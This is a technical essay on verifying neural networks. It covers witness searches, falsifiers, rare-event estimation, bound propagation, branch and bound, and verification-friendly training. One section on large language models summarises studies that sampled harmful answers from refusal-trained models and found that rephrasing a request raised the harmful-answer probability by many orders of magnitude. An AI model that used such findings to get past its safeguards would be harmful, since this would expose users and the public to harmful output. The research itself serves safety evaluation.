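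The attack by Liu and colleagues is designed to widen the gap between the most likely wrong label and the correct one. It first lowers the probability of the correct label, then lowers those of the competing labels one after another so that probability collects on a single wrong one. Liu and colleagues report that it is stronger than earlier gradient attacks and uses computing time more efficiently. A search on a single unit doesn't have to deal with competing labels, because the sign of the pre-activation decides the unit's state and the search increases the pre-activation directly.

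Solvers can supply starting points as well. Serra and colleagues found that inputs taken from their solver's relaxation worked better than random ones.

### Falsifiers

A falsifier searches for violations of a property without trying to prove that the property holds. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer distinguish two families of falsifiers in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*. Adversarial attacks handle large networks well, but they check only whether some input in a region changes the label. Fuzzers generate inputs at random and can test any condition on the output, but someone has to specify how to alter inputs and how to recognise a violation for each type of property.

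Their tool, DNNF, rewrites general properties so that attacks can handle them. One example is DroNet, a network that steers a drone. It takes an image of 200 by 200 pixels and predicts a steering angle S and a probability of collision P. The property is that whenever P is at most 0.1, S stays between −5 and 5 degrees. The rewriting has four steps:

1. Negate the property. A violation is an image with P ≤ 0.1 and S outside the range.
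2. Split the negation into cases, here S < −5 and S > 5, so that each case is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold.
3. Add a layer in front of the network that converts numbers between 0 and 1 into the allowed range of each input. DroNet's pixels already lie between 0 and 1, so here the layer changes nothing.
4. Add a layer behind the network with one ReLU per inequality, which measures by how much the inequality fails, and sum the results.

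For the case S < −5, the sum is ReLU(S + 5) + ReLU(P − 0.1), apart from a tiny correction because the inequality is strict. An image with S = −3 and P = 0.3 gives 2 + 0.2 = 2.2. An image with S = −7 and P = 0.05 gives 0, so it violates the property. The extended network acts as a classifier with two labels, "sum above 0" and "sum equal to 0", so any attack that can change a label can be used to search for a violation. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the rewritten ones do.

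Stability is easy to put in this format. We cut the example network off at V and add ReLU(δ − V), where δ is a very small positive number. This term is 0 only if V is at least δ, so an input that makes it 0 refutes "never active". In the same way, an input that makes ReLU(V + δ) equal to 0 refutes "never inactive".

The approach is still in use. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains networks to imitate physical systems and then uses DNNF to run FGSM, PGD and other attacks on them. Shriver's newer tool, Agate, merges all the cases into a single network.

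### Searching faster

Recent gains come partly from using GPUs better. A GPU can run a network on a batch of inputs in little more time than on one, but many fuzzers still alter and test one input at a time. Zhang and Sui rebuilt the fuzzing loop to work on batches, with up to 199 properties of the same network in each batch. Each round applies one kind of change to every input in the batch: a gradient step (50% probability), random noise (30%) or a random push towards the limits of the domain (20%). The step size can vary with the width of each input's range, and clipping keeps the results inside the domain. Inputs that reveal a violation or cover a new unit are more likely to be starting points later.

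They compared this batch version with their own one-at-a-time version, which had 60 seconds for each property. The batch version had 60 seconds in total for all of a network's properties.

| Benchmark | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batch | Violations, one at a time | Violations, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
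| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The speedup is large, but for disproof, the time to the first violation is more relevant than the number of violations. The traffic-sign benchmark has fewer than 50 properties, so most of the 75,208 violations are further witnesses against properties the tool had already refuted. On all three benchmarks, the batch version found its first violation in 0.06 to 1.2 seconds, while the other version took about 60 seconds. The 60-second figure may partly reflect the experiment's setup, since 60 seconds is also the time limit per property.

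Other tools search one part of the domain at a time. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses the bounds for each part to look for a violation inside it. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) start with the parts that seem most likely to contain a violation. The latter reports speedups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10.

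Plain PGD is nevertheless hard to improve on by much. The 2026 competition included a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which runs PGD, tries a quick method of proof, and then stops. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 violations without a GPU, 85% as many as the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, which found 1,182. It completed only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's 1,982. These percentages are rough, because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks against the winner's 24 and had 14 results marked as incorrect. But the missing benchmarks could have lowered both counts, and SuperSimple came much closer to the winner on violations than on proofs.

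## What follows when the search finds no witness?

When a search finds no witness, there may be none, the witnesses may be very rare, or the search may have been bad at finding them. The example network has a case of each. A hundred random inputs never activate U, because no input in the square does, and they often miss the 1% of the square where V is active. A gradient search for an input that activates V gets stuck if it starts at the centre. In all three cases the program records the same result, that no input it tried activated the unit.

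### What random samples support

Independent random samples allow a precise statement. Suppose a random input puts the unit in its unseen state with probability p. The chance that n independent samples all miss that state is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent random samples show no change of state, we can say with 95% confidence that p, the probability that a sample shows one, is below about 3/n. If p were larger, the chance of finding no change would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 0.3% for a thousand samples and 0.0003% for a million.

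The 95% means that, for any given unit, the method has at most a 5% chance of producing a false limit. It doesn't mean that the unit has a 95% chance of being stable. If 100 samples all miss V's active state, the rule gives p < 3%, which is correct because p is 1%, but V is still unstable.

We usually test many units with one set of samples, and with 1,000 units, a 5% error rate for each could mean 50 false limits. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 limits hold, we can allow each an error rate of only 0.005%, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 10/n.

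The limit stays above zero for any n. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible MNIST-sized images. To rule out a single witness among them, uniform sampling would have to push the limit below 10^(−1888), which takes more samples than there are images. Testing every image once would be quicker and, if no witness turned up, would prove that there is none among them.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. If x1 is always between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1, V is active half the time instead of 1% of the time. In general, if a new distribution makes no input more than k times as likely as before (k is 100 in this example), p grows by a factor of at most k. No such factor applies when an attacker chooses one particular input, so the limit offers no protection against attacks.

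If n gradient searches from independent random starting points all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all starting points lead to a witness. The steps within a search are not independent samples, so 10,000 steps without a witness do not give a limit of 3/10,000. For V, nearly every starting point leads to a witness, so even a few failed searches would be strong evidence that the unit being tested is not like V. For a new network, nobody knows what share of starting points would succeed if a witness existed.

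The probability that a unit is stable after a search finds no witness depends on the share r of units that are stable and the chance s that the search finds a witness pair for an unstable unit. By Bayes' rule, this probability is r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − s)). If 20% of units are stable and the search finds witnesses for 90% of the unstable ones, the probability is 71%. If it finds witnesses for 99%, the probability is 96%. Estimating r and s reliably requires similar networks whose units an exact method has already classified as stable or unstable.

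Some users may need only a limit on p. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that correctness claims about neural networks should be probabilistic. They reason that because training is random, a network is unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and that failures on very unlikely inputs may not matter. On this view, a proof for all inputs is more than necessary, and a single counterexample doesn't show that the failure rate is too high. This is reasonable when inputs come from a known distribution, but it doesn't help against an attacker or when a compressed network has to match the original on every input.

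### Estimating how rare a state is

Plain sampling estimates very small probabilities poorly. The typical error of an estimate from n samples is about √(p/n), which is larger than p when p is below 1/n. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that guessing zero is then more accurate.

Adaptive multilevel splitting can go further by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts this method to language models. V is active when x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.9. They differ by more than 0.5 on 25% of the square, by more than 0.75 on 25% of that part, and by more than 0.9 on 16% of that smaller part. Multiplying the three shares gives 1%, the share of the square where V is active.

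The algorithm keeps a population of points and repeats the following steps:

1. Set a level that a reasonable share of the points exceed, and record the share.
2. Discard the points below the level and replace them with copies of the others.
3. Move the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level.

If a quarter of the points survive each round, 15 rounds are enough to estimate a probability of about one in a billion. When the points are network inputs, any that pass the final level are witnesses. But the method needs a pre-activation that rises gradually towards the witnesses. If the points get stuck at a local maximum, the estimate is zero and the search again finds no witness.

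Wu and colleagues estimate the probability from the weights instead of running inputs. Their method starts from a normal distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer changes the averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics of the values passing through it. In one test, they estimated how often a weighted sum exceeds 3 after three ReLU layers of 256 units. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples would take, they kept the relative error under 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000.

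These networks had random weights, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. The method also produces no witness, and because its estimates have some error, a tiny estimate could mean that a state is either rare or impossible.

### Treating unseen states as impossible

Serra and colleagues tested what happens if you treat an empty search as a proof. Their exact method depends on a solver that can't handle very large networks, so they tried stopping after the quick pass over the training set and assuming that every unit still without a witness pair was stable. They then ran the network on the test set, a separate collection of images, and counted how many of these units changed state. The last column below is the product of the two averages, so it is approximate.

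| Dataset | Units assumed stable | Share of these that the test set showed to be unstable | Errors per 1,000 units in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31.93% | 1.16% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.86% | 0.60% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.98% | 1.19% | 5.0 |

The shortcut's measured error rates are low, but they are only lower limits because the test set is a sample. Each test set has 10,000 images, compared with 60,000 in the MNIST training set and 50,000 in each of the other two training sets. A state that occurs on one image in 60,000 has only a 15% chance of appearing in the test set. The training and test images also come from the same source, so both sets leave much the same parts of the input domain unexplored.

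If a single unit stays in one state throughout the test set, the rule of three implies that it takes the other state on fewer than 3 in 10,000 images of the same kind. The training images don't support the rule in the same way, because training adjusted the weights to them, so they are not independent samples of how the finished network behaves.

Serra and colleagues also tried the shortcut on LeNet, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, 1.06% of the supposedly stable units turned out to be unstable on the test set. Removing these units along with the others had no net effect on accuracy across a range of training settings, although the smaller network may have misclassified some images that the original got right, and vice versa. The shortcut may be good enough for a user who only wants similar accuracy on similar images, but the smaller network is no longer guaranteed to compute the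 same function as the original.

Another compromise is to prove stability on a smaller domain. For MNIST, Serra and colleagues restricted the sum of an image's pixel values to between 15 and 320, the range they observed in the data, instead of between 0 and 784. Among runs that finished within the time limit, the restriction made the exact method faster in 69.6% of cases and reduced the geometric mean of its running time by 17.7%. The guarantee covers every image in the narrower range, including ones that look nothing like digits.

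### How close attacks come to the exact answer

Marro and Lombardi compared attacks with an exact solver, MIPVerify, on small image classifiers. They measured each image's distance to the decision boundary, which is the smallest change that produces a different label, measured by the largest difference in any pixel's value. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran six published attacks, including PGD, and a seventh that added random noise, and for each image kept the closest relabelled version that any attack found.

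| Attack settings | Average overestimate, MNIST | Average overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Faster | 4.65% | 2.04% |

The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The thorough attacks and the exact solver together took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

An overestimate of 4% leads to a wrong answer only when the allowed change falls within a narrow range. Suppose the nearest relabelled image is at a distance of 0.100 and the attacks find one at 0.104. A user relying on the attacks would wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust if the allowed change is between 0.100 and 0.104, but would be right for any other limit. The error was also predictable, because a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained over 99% of the variation in the exact distances. A user could therefore correct for most of the overestimate. Marro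 and Lombardi nevertheless state that a failed heuristic attack does not guarantee robustness.

Attacks may do worse on the images left out of the comparison because the solver could not establish the exact distance, on average 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10. They may also do worse on networks too large for an exact solver, where nobody can repeat the comparison.

The task also differs from searching for a unit's unseen state. A classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, so there was always a witness at some distance. A stable unit has no witness, and an unstable unit may have witnesses only in a remote part of the domain. The measurements show how precisely attacks locate the nearest witness, but not how often they find none when some exist.

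### Witnesses that nobody can find

Some networks have witnesses that no known method can find in a reasonable time. We can build such a network from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but there is no publicly known, practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

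ReLU networks can compute Boolean formulas, as Marro and Lombardi's hardness proofs exploit, and with enough layers they can also multiply binary numbers. Let N be the product of two secret primes. The network's inputs are the binary digits of two numbers smaller than N. Its layers compute a value g that is 1 if both numbers are greater than 1 and their product is N, and 0 for every other pair. The final unit has the pre-activation

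y = g(x) − ½ − K · Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).

The last term penalizes inputs between 0 and 1, which might otherwise activate the unit without encoding factors of N. It measures how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1, and one ReLU per input can compute it, since min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) = xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1). We choose K at least as large as the fastest rate at which g can change with any single input. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 may then lower g, but it removes a penalty at least as large as that drop, so y never falls. Anyone who finds inputs that activate the unit can therefore round them and read off the factors of N.

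The person who chose the primes has a witness and can check it in one forward pass. For anyone else, finding a witness is as hard as factoring N. A random input is a witness with probability below 10^(−1000), and gradients are not known to help, because two numbers whose product is close to N are usually far from its factors.

Even so, it's easy to prove that the unit is unstable without finding a witness pair. Fast tests can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors, and if N is not prime, some input activates the unit. But this argument relies on knowing what the network computes, and a general verifier would have only the weights.

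Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a unit, because training examples would almost never activate it. Someone who constructs or edits a network could add one deliberately, as benchmark designers plant witnesses to catch verifiers that report false proofs. Marro and Lombardi cite a defensive use of cryptography, in which every input must carry a valid digital signature that an attacker with limited computing power can't forge.

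### Large language models

No complete proof method runs on a large language model, so claims that a model never does something rest on failed searches for a counterexample. A model usually picks its words at random, so testing even one prompt takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, an automated judge rated its answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one answer rated harmful. Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original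 model was to give it. Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. Rephrasing one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10^(−12) to 1.5 × 10^(−3).

The number of uses also matters, because a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day at a million requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Parulekar and Liu used a benchmark from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which small models produce a chosen word with a probability between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5).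 Searches over input text often found no trigger for the rarest words and gave an estimate of zero, although 4.3 billion random inputs had shown that triggers exist. Parulekar and Liu get fewer zeros by applying splitting to the model's internal values, but some of the values they reach may not correspond to any text. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on harmful behaviour.

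## How is stability proved for every input, and what does the proof cost?

An upper limit on a unit's pre-activation proves that the unit is never active if the limit holds for every input in the domain and is no greater than 0. The limit doesn't have to be exact. Fast methods give loose limits, and stronger methods give tighter ones but take more computation, so verifiers usually start with the fast ones.

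### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. If each value hⱼ that enters a unit lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the unit's pre-activation is at most

b + Σ max(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ),

and the same formula with min gives the lower limit. The ReLU then turns any negative end of the range into 0.

In the example network, x1 − x2, x2 − x1 and x1 + x2 − 1 all lie between −1 and 1, so a, b and c lie between 0 and 1. For the second layer, interval arithmetic then gives ranges of [−1.5, 0.5] for U, [−0.9, 1.1] for V and [−1.2, 0.8] for W. Each range includes both negative and positive values, so interval arithmetic cannot determine whether any of the three units is stable.

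The true maximum of U is −0.5. The limit of 0.5 comes from combining a = 1 with b = 1, but no input produces both values. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of the method, which ignores how the states of different units depend on each other. The paper also finds that the ranges typically grow exponentially with depth. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) gives a formula that explains this growth. The width of a unit's range is the sum of the widths of its inputs' ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If those absolute values add up to 3 for every unit, the ranges can triple at each layer and become 243 times as wide after five layers.

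Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Luna, a program that LeCates and Wu (2026) present in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, therefore runs it first and applies stronger methods only to the units that remain undecided.

### Straight lines instead of ranges

A stronger method keeps track of how a and b depend on the inputs. Suppose a pre-activation y lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. The graph of the ReLU bends at 0, and the straight line joining its two ends lies on or above it:

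ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Together with ReLU(y) ≥ 0 and ReLU(y) ≥ y, this line encloses a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation. For l = −1 and u = 1, the case that Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) draw in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, the upper line is (y + 1)/2. This gives

a ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and b ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2.

When we add the two inequalities, the inputs cancel and leave a + b ≤ 1, so U ≤ −0.5. This proves in a few lines, without running the network, that U is stably inactive over the whole square.

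For W, the relaxation gives c ≤ (x1 + x2)/2, so a + c ≤ x1 + ½ ≤ 1.5 and W ≤ 0.3. This bound is tighter than the 0.8 from interval arithmetic, but it still doesn't determine whether the unit is stable.

Leading verifiers use a version of this that avoids solving a linear program. For each undecided ReLU, they keep one line above the graph and one below it, then substitute these lines backwards through the network until the bound depends only on the inputs. CROWN and DeepPoly are two names for this analysis. The lower line can be αy for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the slope affects how tight the bound is. Using slope 1 for a and slope 0 for b gives a + b ≥ x1 − x2 ≥ −1. With equal slopes, the inputs cancel again and we get the exact lower bound, a + b ≥ 0.

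α-CROWN follows the gradient to search for good slopes, much as an attack does to search for a witness. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so stopping the search early only makes the limit looser, whereas an attack that stops too early finds nothing. On benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, LeCates and Wu report that Luna's limits were at least as tight as those of the standard α-CROWN implementation and that Luna ran faster overall. A further variant, β-CROWN, also accounts for case splits.

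The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes another extension, SDP-CROWN, which tightens the limits with semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that needs more computation. The survey reports that SDP-CROWN still handles networks with tens of thousands of units. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that tools based on propagating bounds have won every recent edition of the competition.

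### Splitting W into cases

The relaxation is loose for W because it allows a and c to be larger than they really are. If we assume a unit is on or off, its output is a known linear function and needs no relaxation. Three cases are enough for W.

| Case | Inputs it covers | W | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| c off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | a − 1.2 | −0.2, since a ≤ 1 |
| c on, a off | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 2.2 | −0.2, since x1 + x2 ≤ 2 |
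| c on, a on | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | 2x1 − 2.2 | −0.2, since x1 ≤ 1 |

The cases cover the square, so W never exceeds −0.2. Splitting on c alone wouldn't have been enough. With c on and a undecided, the relaxation still allows a = 0.5 at the corner (1, 1), where c = 1, so the limit stays at 0.3.

For V, the pair (0, 0) and (1, 0) was enough to disprove stability. For W, a reader has to check all three limits and that the cases cover the whole square. Without the third row of the table, the other two would still be correct, but W could be positive in the triangle they don't cover.

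The general procedure is branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers were special cases of it. Applied to the claim that a unit is never active, it works as follows:

1. Take an open case and compute an upper limit on the pre-activation. If the limit is at most 0, close the case.
2. Otherwise, run the network on an input from that case. If the unit is active, the input refutes the claim and the search ends.
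3. Otherwise, split the case in two and return to step 1.

The claim holds once no open cases remain.

Step 3 can also split the input domain. If we cut the square into four equal horizontal strips and apply the triangle relaxation to each, the upper limits on W are 0, −0.05, −0.05 and 0, which also proves that W is never active. This works well with two inputs, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce 2^784 boxes. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting ineffective on convolutional image networks and developed a fast rule for choosing which ReLU to split instead.

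One split often fixes the state of other units too. In the case where a is on, x1 is at least x2, so b must be off. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* uses this systematically by checking, after each split, which units have become stable on the remaining part of the domain.

### Can a better relaxation replace the cases?

For W, a relaxation that treats a and c together, using the tightest possible linear constraints on the pair, gives a + c ≤ 1 and therefore W ≤ −0.2 without any split. Verifiers use such multi-neuron relaxations, but these take much more computation than handling one unit at a time.

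Mao and colleagues prove, however, that even the tightest relaxation of whole layers gives inexact limits for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never the midpoint (1, 1). The relaxation has to describe the possible outputs as a convex set, which contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so it includes (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the first layer's outputs. The true minimum is 1, but the relaxation can't give a lower limit above 0. The problem remains when several layers are treated together, provided the number of layers is fixed in advance.

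Mao and colleagues also prove that exact limits are possible if one divides the domain into suitable convex pieces, or rewrites the network with extra units that leave its function unchanged. Dividing the domain is another form of case splitting, and it needs fewer pieces with a multi-neuron relaxation than with one that handles each unit separately.

### The exact encoding

Another approach is to describe the network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and leave the splitting to a general-purpose solver. An MILP is a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, Serra and colleagues use its output h, a second quantity h′ = max(0, −y) and a variable z for its state:

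- y = w · x + b = h − h′
- 0 ≤ h ≤ M·z
- 0 ≤ h′ ≤ μ·(1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

If z = 1, then h′ must be 0, so h = y and y can't be negative. If z = 0, then h must be 0, so y = −h′ and y can't be positive. The constants M and μ have to be at least as large as h and h′ can ever get. For a, interval arithmetic shows that M = μ = 1 is enough.

If the constants are too small, the encoding excludes valid inputs. For example, setting M = 0.5 for both a and b would exclude every point where x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.5. The solver would then return a maximum of −0.4 for V and wrongly certify an unstable unit as stable.

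Constants that are too large do no harm to correctness, but they slow the solver down. MILP solvers get their limits by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, and the constraints then reduce to

h ≤ M(y + μ)/(M + μ).

With M = u and μ = −l, this is the upper line of the triangle. Setting M = μ = 10 for a and b raises the limit on U from −0.5 to 8.5, so the solver has to split cases to prove what it could prove immediately with the tight constants.

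Solving two optimisation problems now shows whether a unit is stable. One maximises the unit's pre-activation and the other minimises it, over all inputs in the domain and subject to the constraints for every unit in the earlier layers. If the maximum is positive and the minimum is negative, the inputs that attain them form a witness pair. Otherwise the unit is stable. For V, the solver would find a maximum of 0.1 at a corner such as (1, 0) and a minimum of −0.9 on the diagonal.

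The solver can stop at the first input that makes V positive, without finding the exact maximum of V. Checking a network with N units requires solving up to 2N such problems, each of them NP-hard in general. Serra and colleagues note that this doesn't scale to large networks, so they search for all the units' missing states together.

### How the number of cases grows

In the worst case, a proof must check each of the 2^k on/off patterns of the k undecided earlier units separately. Proving one of these units stable halves the number of patterns, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify*. This is why verifiers put so much effort into limits that are quick to compute. If a pass of interval arithmetic settles ten units, it divides the worst-case number of patterns by 1,024.

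Most proofs need far fewer cases than the worst case. W depends on a and c, which have four on/off patterns between them, but one limit covered both patterns with c off. Other patterns need no check because they are impossible, such as a and b both having a positive pre-activation.

A proof can still require an enormous number of subproblems. One task in *Clip-and-Verify* is to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable over a large range of starting states. The standard version of α,β-CROWN hadn't finished after three days. With Zhou and colleagues' tighter limits, it finished in about 22 hours, after working through 1.1 billion subproblems.

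The method reuses information from the case splits. For example, if the inputs can't be negative and a case requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, neither input can exceed 0.5, so the program can shrink the input box and tighten the limits on every unit. A more thorough version uses the constraint to tighten the limits on individual units directly. The table compares the thorough version with α,β-CROWN on three competition benchmarks.

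| Benchmark | Subproblems before | Subproblems after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, the number of subproblems fell by 96%, but the running time fell by only 27% because each remaining subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, the extra work on each subproblem took more time than having fewer subproblems saved. The simpler version, which only shrinks the box, left more subproblems on nn4sys (2.7 million) and finished in 1,194 seconds. The number of subproblems is therefore by itself a poor measure of running time.

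The time per case has also fallen. Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU routine for tightening limits with the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations. Their routine took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy.

### A loose limit is not a witness

These are the upper limits on the three second-layer units:

| Unit | Interval arithmetic | Triangle relaxation | True maximum |
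|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| V | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| W | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Under the triangle relaxation, W has a higher limit than V, yet W is stable and V isn't. A positive limit means only that the method failed to prove the unit inactive. The size of the limit doesn't indicate how likely it is that the unit can be active.

A point where the relaxation reaches its limit isn't necessarily a witness either. For W, the relaxation allows 0.3 at (1, 0.5) by setting a and c to 0.75, but running the network there gives a = c = 0.5 and W = −0.2. The same can happen with V, even though its limit of 0.1 is exact, because the relaxation allows a + b = 1 at every point of the square, including the centre, where the real value of V is −0.9. A verifier therefore has to run the network on any such point before reporting it as a counterexample.

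Many papers call a unit "unstable" whenever its computed range contains both signs. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) do so in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, as does Tsay. By that definition, U is unstable under interval arithmetic but stable under the triangle relaxation, even though the unit is the same. "Undecided" is a better word for a unit whose computed range contains both signs, and published counts of "unstable" units are often counts of undecided ones.

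Quickly computed limits prove some units stable and a search proves others unstable, but the two methods together usually leave some units undecided. The same is true of properties of whole networks. In one benchmark of CIFAR-100 classifiers, Zhou and colleagues proved 131 properties and give 168 as the most that anyone could prove. The other 37 remained undecided within the time limit, so a proof or a counterexample could still be found for each.

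### When the proof is the easier half

A proof takes little compute when the unit's true maximum is so far below 0 that even a loose upper limit is negative. If U's bias were −2.5 instead of −1.5, interval arithmetic would give U ≤ −0.5, and the proof would take about as long as one forward pass. A search could test perhaps one or two inputs in that time. If two random inputs put U in the same state, we know with 95% confidence only that the other state has a probability below 78%. Sampling more inputs would still not prove that U is stable for all of them.

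Small domains help in the same way, because they narrow every range. If x1 and x2 can only vary between 0 and 0.4, then a and b are at most 0.4 and c is always off. A single pass of interval arithmetic then gives U ≤ −0.7, V ≤ −0.1 and W ≤ −0.8, which proves all three units inactive. If we instead divide the original square just once, at x1 = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives U ≤ 0 on each half. Two passes therefore prove that U is inactive on the whole square, which one pass couldn't do.

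Verifiers can sometimes reuse a proof. If a verifier has shown that every combination of values in some box at the third layer leads to the correct label, any later query whose third-layer values fall inside the box needs no further work. But if a box is large enough to cover many queries, every unit that is undecided for any of them is also undecided for the box, which may be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues built a tool that decides where and whether to use such boxes. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the previous way of using them.

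### Training networks that are easier to prove things about

Training affects both the margins and the widths of the ranges. ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, narrows the ranges because each width is a sum of absolute weights times earlier widths. Xiao and colleagues encouraged stable units in image classifiers by using the penalty −tanh(1 + u·l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits on a unit's pre-activation. The penalty is high when the range contains both signs, because u·l is then negative.

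Tsay tested this penalty and several new ones on a different task. The networks approximate a mathematical function, and an MILP solver searches for the lowest output over the whole input domain. One new penalty is the average width of the ranges. Another is the smaller of −l and u for each undecided unit, which is how far its range would have to move to make the unit stable. The table gives results for networks that approximate the Himmelblau function, a standard test problem with two inputs, using five layers of 25 units. Every penalty has a weight of 0.001, and the last column is an average over three test functions.

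| Penalty | Undecided units, of 125 | Solving time | Test error relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 |
| ℓ1 | 85.2 | 2.9 s | 352 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 123.0 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 |
| Distance to stability | 53.7 | 0.74 s | 1.34 |
| Width of ranges | 51.2 | 0.23 s | 1.75 |

The ℓ1 row looks worse than it should because that penalty sums over all the network's weights while the new ones average over units, so the same coefficient makes the ℓ1 penalty much stronger. Still, the two new penalties cut the solving time by a factor of more than 2,000 with a moderate loss of accuracy. With a tenth of that coefficient, the width penalty left 79 units undecided and cut the solving time to 1.7 seconds, and the average test error was 22% lower than with no penalty.

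The older penalty probably fails here because the ranges are wide. When u·l is far below 0, tanh is almost flat, so training gets hardly any signal about which way to move the limits. Tsay also suggests a weak gradient as the reason.

Tsay also tried penalising the gap between the relaxation and the true output at the training points. With a weight of 0.0001, this reduced the solver's relaxation gap from 351 to 0.01 but left all 125 units undecided, and the solver still needed 582 seconds. Adding the width penalty at the same weight cut the time to 0.6 seconds. Making units provably stable removed many of the case splits that were still needed despite tight limits on the final output.

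Networks can also be trained for stability without computing any limits, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. For each training image, their method follows the gradient to a nearby image on which the units behave as differently as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This is a witness search aimed at all the units together, and it makes the later proof easier. They report verification up to 450% faster with accuracy preserved. Ordinary adversarial training also searches for bad inputs, but it looks only at the final label. Liu, Zhao and colleagues observe that it typically makes networks more robust without making them easier to verify, so proofs can stay just as hard even as counterexamples become rarer.

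## How can a single search sort all the units of a network?

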